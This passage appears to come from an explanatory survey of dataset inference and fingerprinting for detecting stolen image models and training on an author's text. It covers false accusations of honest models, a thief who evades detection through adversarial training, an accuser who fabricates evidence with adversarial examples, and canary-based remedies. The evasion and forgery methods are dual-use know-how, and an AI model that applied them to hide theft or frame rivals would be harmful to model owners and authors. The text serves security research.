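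In return, the owner avoids the retraining and loss of accuracy that come with a watermark. In his 2023 talk, as Ali reports, Papernot pointed out that watermarks and membership-style tests both take effect only after a theft. He proposed discouraging theft beforehand by making users solve computational puzzles before they get answers, with the puzzles hard enough that extraction takes a lot of time and computation.

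The 2021 procedure also works only on models that sort inputs into classes. An *encoder* turns an image into a long list of numbers that other programs can use. If it was trained on unlabelled images, it has no classes and so no boundaries to measure. In *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models*, Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues (2022), from Papernot's group, replace the margin with a statistical model of the encoder's outputs. They fit this model to the outputs for one part of the private data, then test whether outputs for the rest match it better than outputs for new data do. They report that in a well-trained encoder the difference is minimal for any one example, but that pooling many examples makes it clear enough to identify stolen copies.

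## Where dataset inference goes wrong, and its use on language models

Dataset inference can falsely implicate a company that has never touched the owner's model or data. Szyller and colleagues showed this by replacing the flawed control from the 2021 paper. That control was a model trained on the public examples, whereas a real competitor would have trained on other images. Training on the public examples tended to increase the model's margins on them, which biased the comparison towards finding it innocent.

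### Honest models that look stolen

Szyller and colleagues randomly split CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images in half. They trained the victim model on one half and an independent model on the other, kept the test images as the public data, and otherwise used the original code. The table gives results for this experiment and a similar one on CIFAR-100, averaged over five runs of Blind Walk with ten private examples.

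| Suspect model | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 p-value | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim model itself | 87% | 10⁻¹⁸ | 65% | 10⁻³⁰ |
| Independent, trained on the other half | 87% | 10⁻⁸ | 66% | 10⁻² |
| The 2021 control, trained on the public data | 64% | 0.46 | 51% | 0.67 |

On CIFAR-10, an owner would have accused the independent model with great confidence. Revealing more examples, up to 100, only strengthened the false accusation.

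Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022) found the same error in *MOVE* with two networks of different designs. They trained each on a separate half of CIFAR-10's training images, and dataset inference flagged each as stolen from the other, with p-values of 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵. Several of the same researchers repeated the experiment in *Holmes* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) with networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned, and got p-values of 10⁻⁴⁸ and 10⁻²⁸. They suggest that models trained on similar data learn similar features, which the test wrongly treats as traces of the owner's data.

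Similar training data might make an independent model look like a copy, but that doesn't explain all the results, because it's hard to see why it would make an independent model look more suspicious than an actual copy. In the main white-box comparison on CIFAR-10 by Li and colleagues, an independent model got a p-value of 10⁻³¹ and an exact copy of the victim model only 10⁻⁴. Liu and colleagues also used dataset inference to score independent and copied models, on a scale that runs up to 100. On CIFAR-10, the highest score among the independent models was 90.0 and the lowest among the copies was 72.8, so no threshold could have separated the two groups.

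The entangled watermark made the opposite error in Li and colleagues' tests. It never flagged an independent model as stolen, but at the 1% level it missed every copy made by querying the victim. Li and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which repaints some training images in the style of an oil painting, keeps their labels, and checks the suspect model for traces of that style. This method made neither error in their tests, but when Zhu and colleagues tried it on a fine-tuned victim model, it failed to detect even a direct copy (p = 0.55).

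### What might cause the false accusations

Szyller and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation based on the linear model from the 2021 paper. If the owner reveals k private examples, the training set has m examples and each example contains D numbers of noise, they put the chance of accusing an independent model at

1 − Φ( √(kD) / (2√(2m)) ).

With D = 10 and m = 50,000, this is about 0.49 for ten examples and still 0.309 for 10,000. An owner of medical records could hardly reveal 10,000 of them.

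They choose a small D because noise hurts accuracy. Under their assumptions, the model is right on new data at most 99.9% of the time when D is 10, and at most 62% when D is 1,000. But these limits assume a weak signal in the part of each example that indicates the correct answer. By their own formula, the model could be accurate even with a large D if that signal were stronger.

The bound also assumes a different decision rule from the 2021 test. Under the bound's rule, the owner accuses whenever the difference between the two average margins exceeds half the gap expected in a stolen model. With few examples, that difference is mostly chance, so the owner wrongly accuses an independently trained model almost half the time. The 2021 t-test should usually return "inconclusive" in that case.

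For real networks, Szyller and colleagues prove that two models of the same design, trained on data from the same distribution, have nearly equal average margins with probability at least one half. They conclude that false positives are at least that likely. This doesn't follow, because a test that can't distinguish the two models might return a negative result for both.

Neither proof explains the experiment's result. In the linear model, false accusations become rarer as the owner reveals more examples, but in the experiment the evidence against the honest model kept growing. That pattern suggests that the two sets of images really differed, even though the honest model had trained on neither. If the sets were interchangeable and the regressor had learned from neither, a test at the 1% level should accuse an honest model only about once in 100 tries.

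It seems to follow that either CIFAR-10's training and test images differ in some way that affects margins, or training the regressor on the same two sets that the test compares affects the result. Szyller and colleagues did not test this inference directly. One could check it by shuffling all 60,000 images together before dividing them, and by fitting the regressor on examples not used in the final comparison.

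They tried two repairs. They suspected that the regressor had learned the public data too closely, so they added 10,000 images from the independent model's half, but the p-value for the honest model fell further, to 10⁻¹¹. A larger regressor gave a p-value of 10⁻⁷. They call the problem open and advise using dataset inference only when the owner's data come from a definitely unique source. That is hard to guarantee, because two banks, for example, might buy synthetic financial records from the same vendor and train honest models on data that no test could distinguish.

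Szyller and colleagues thank the 2021 authors for feedback on the work. Maini and Papernot's later version for language models fits its regressor on one part of the data and tests on another, and requires the two sets to match.

### A thief who hides the margin

Dataset inference also misses some stolen models. Szyller and colleagues gave a thief the owner's entire training set and the victim model's design, which should make the theft easy to detect. The thief then used *adversarial training*, which at each step alters the training images slightly so that the model misclassifies them, and trains the model on the altered images with the correct labels. The resulting model's predictions stay steady when noise is added to an image, and this stability disturbs the measurements that Blind Walk relies on.

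With ten private examples, the test gave p = 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and 0.43 on CIFAR-100, so the verdict would be "inconclusive". Evading the test lowered the accuracy of the thief's model from 92% to 86% on CIFAR-10 and from 73% to 60% on CIFAR-100. Szyller and colleagues point to newer training methods that lose less accuracy. Letting Blind Walk take up to 200 steps instead of 50 did not help the owner.

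The same trick should work for a thief who copies the model through queries, but a thief who has only the parameters may lack the data to retrain them. The experiments used only the black-box test, so they don't show whether a court with white-box access could catch a thief who uses the trick.

### A dishonest accuser

Liu and colleagues dropped the assumption that the owner is honest. They showed that a dishonest owner could manufacture evidence against a model that nobody had stolen, under either entangled watermarks or dataset inference.

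Their attack relies on *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. An alteration that fools one model often fools others trained for the same task. The accuser trains several models, finds alterations that work on all of them, and can expect them to work on a stranger's model too. To fake an entangled watermark, the accuser alters images until ordinary models give the chosen label, then presents them as the secret watermark inputs. To fake dataset inference, the accuser alters the supposedly private examples so that they lie unusually far from the decision boundaries of any competent model. The regressor then finds the difference it treats as evidence of theft, even in models that weren't stolen.

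On CIFAR-10, the fake entangled watermark had a success rate of 69.3% on an independent model with a different design and different training data. This exceeded the strictest threshold Liu and colleagues considered, 64%, which was the lowest rate among real copies. The fake dataset inference claim scored 100, the maximum. They also attacked Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial image-analysis service that they could only query. It scored 0.0 in an honest run of dataset inference and 99.9 in the dishonest run. Making the false evidence for CIFAR-10 took less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor, after about three hours of training the models used to craft it.

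Registering evidence in advance would prevent some false accusations. If the owner deposits the model and the evidence under a secure timestamp, nobody can wait for a rival's model to appear and then search for inputs that make it look stolen. But Liu and colleagues already assumed such a timestamp. Their accuser can register false evidence before the rival's model exists because the evidence works against almost any model.

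A judge can also train several independent models and run the evidence on them. If it incriminates them all, the judge should reject the claim. An accuser might copy the judge's models through repeated disputes and craft evidence that doesn't incriminate them, so Liu and colleagues recommend limiting disputes or making them expensive. The judge could also choose the watermark inputs, but every owner would then have to involve the judge before releasing a model. Liu and colleagues say that having the judge choose the inputs doesn't work for dataset inference, because the accuser can doctor the training data beforehand.

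Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FIT-Print*, showed that false claims also work against three other fingerprinting methods, but did not test entangled watermarks or dataset inference. Those three methods treat two models as related if they respond alike to chosen inputs. The accuser therefore picks unusually easy inputs, which every good model answers correctly with high confidence, so independent models look like copies. As a remedy, Shao and colleagues require the owner to register a target pattern of 256 bits, such as a small logo, and then find inputs on which the model's responses reproduce the pattern. If each bit from an unrelated model is like a coin toss, the chance of a close enough match is at most one in a billion. In their tests, this method flagged none of 144 independent models as copies.

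### From stolen models to used text

In *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024), Papernot and several earlier collaborators applied dataset inference to a different question, whether a company trained a language model on a particular author's writing. There need not be a victim model, since the author may be a novelist with no model of their own.

A language model assigns a probability to each *token* (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. Its *loss* on a passage is low when it assigns high probabilities to the passage's tokens. Training lowers the loss on the training text, so a simple test of whether a passage was in the training data is to check whether its loss is low. This test can fail because some passages are easy to predict even if the model wasn't trained on them, and because the largest models usually train on each passage only once, which may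 lower its loss only slightly.

Maini and colleagues first showed that a leading membership test had looked better than it was. Its inventors had compared Wikipedia articles written before 2023, which the models had seen, with later articles, which the models had not seen. The test ranked a seen article above an unseen one about 70% of the time. On a random split of Wikipedia text from the same period, the figure was close to 50%, no better than guessing. When they compared older articles that the models had not seen with the later ones, the figure went back up to about 70%, because the test had been detecting the age of the text.

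Their own method pools many weak tests over many passages. The author supplies a *suspect set* of published passages and a *held-out set* of similar passages that the company cannot have seen, such as unpublished drafts. A trusted third party, the arbiter, divides each set into two parts and then:

1. computes 52 membership scores for every passage, including the loss, the loss on only the least likely tokens, and the change in loss after someone adds typing errors or swaps in synonyms;
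2. uses the first part of each set to fit a linear formula that weights the scores to separate suspect passages from held-out ones;
3. applies that formula to the remaining passages and runs a t-test on the difference between the two averages.

The weights must be fitted separately for each kind of text, because no single score worked on all of them. The arbiter also needs the model's loss values, which many commercial services do not reveal.

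Maini and colleagues tested the method on Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public text collection called the Pile. The Pile has 20 subsets, such as Wikipedia and scientific papers, each with a validation portion kept out of training. On the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, the method detected the training data in all 20 subsets at their threshold of p < 0.1, and many p-values were around 10⁻³⁰. About 100 passages were enough for more than half of the subsets, and 1,000 were enough for all of them. Detection was harder in smaller models and in models trained on data with duplicate passages removed.

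A threshold of 0.1 sounds lenient, but Maini and colleagues repeated each test on ten random divisions of the data and combined the p-values by a strict rule:

p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₀).

The combined p-value can never be smaller than the largest of the ten. Ten p-values of 0.05, for example, combine to 0.40. The harmonic mean in the 2021 paper instead pulled the result toward the smallest values.

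They tested for false positives by comparing two halves of each validation set, which the model had not seen, and found none. But two random halves of one set are certain to match, so this check doesn't show what happens when an author's held-out passages differ slightly from the published ones. A p-value of 10⁻³⁰ with 1,000 passages in each group means that the average scores differ by about half a standard deviation, a much stronger signal than most of the single tests gave. Combining the scores may have produced that signal, or the formula may have picked up some other difference between the training and validation texts. Running the same comparison on a model that had never trained on the Pile would help show which explanation is right.

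### Why a matching held-out set is hard to find

The method depends on the held-out set, because the formula can pick up any difference between that set and the published passages. If the published passages are more polished than the drafts, a model may give them a lower loss without having trained on them. Maini and colleagues describe a central limitation of the method as the need for both sets to come from the same distribution and for the held-out set to have stayed completely private. They argue that drafts of books and articles can meet both conditions.

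Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) disagree in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. They argue that measuring a test's false positive rate would require seeing how the same model behaves when trained without the disputed text. Nobody outside the company that trained the model knows the rest of the training data, and retraining a large model many times would cost too much. Comparing the disputed text with text the model hasn't seen can substitute for retraining only under strict conditions.

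Drafts fail those conditions partly because a final version usually differs from the versions the author rejected. But Zhang and colleagues have a deeper objection, which would apply even to perfectly matched drafts. Publishing a text affects what other people write. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, so that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". If a company removed every excerpt of the books from its training data, its model would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability, because it was trained on encyclopedia entries, reviews and fan pages about him. Comparing the published book with the Leo Osborne version would therefore wrongly indicate that the company had trained on the book.

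This objection is weaker in disputes over stolen models, which dataset inference was designed for, because the owner's training data are private and nobody can have quoted or reviewed them. It is also weaker for an obscure report than for a famous novel, though an author would find it hard to prove that a text had no influence.

An author without drafts might compare work published just before the model's training cutoff with work published just after it. Zhang and colleagues point out that the official cutoff gives only the latest date in the data. The company may have collected that author's website a year earlier. Neither group would then be in the training data, and the test would find nothing even if the company had used all the author's older work.

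### Marking the data in advance

Zhang and colleagues' main remedy is to create the comparison before publication, using a random draw. A newspaper could hide a random nine-digit number in the code of each article's page, where readers won't see or repeat it. Such a planted string is called a *canary*. Later the newspaper measures the model's loss on the real number and on many others it could have drawn.

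If the model never trained on the canary, the real number is just one of the candidates. Among 1,000 candidates, only ten can have the ten lowest losses, so a random draw lands among them at most 1% of the time:

chance of a false accusation ≤ k / N,

where N is the number of candidates and k is the lowest-loss rank that the newspaper accepts as proof. The bound holds for any model, however the company trained it, provided that the draw was random and did not affect anything else in the training data. The newspaper doesn't need to know how an innocent model would behave.

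The guarantee covers only false positives. A company that strips hidden text while cleaning its data would remove this canary. A number the model saw only once may also leave too faint a trace to detect, as happened with nearly all the documents seen once in the experiment by Banaei and colleagues. A newspaper would probably have to mark many articles and pool the results.

The mark can also be in the wording. The owner rewrites the text with a language model that uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens and slightly favours the green ones. A model trained on the result picks up some of the same preference, and Zhang and colleagues report that detection can work when as little as 5% of the training text carries the mark. For text that is already public and unmarked, they suggest making the model reproduce a long, distinctive passage from a short prompt.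 A model that wasn't trained on the passage would be very unlikely to do this by chance.

A random draw could also help the owner of an image model. Before training, the owner could deposit a pool of private examples with a third party, which would randomly choose some to keep out of training. An independent model's outputs would not differ systematically between the two groups, so a t-test with a regressor fitted on separate examples should keep false accusations near the chosen rate. Any doctored examples would be split at random between the groups, which should also defeat the attack that Liu and colleagues used against dataset inference. But the owner would have to plan ahead and give up some training data, and unlike the original dataset inference, the method would not work on models already in use.
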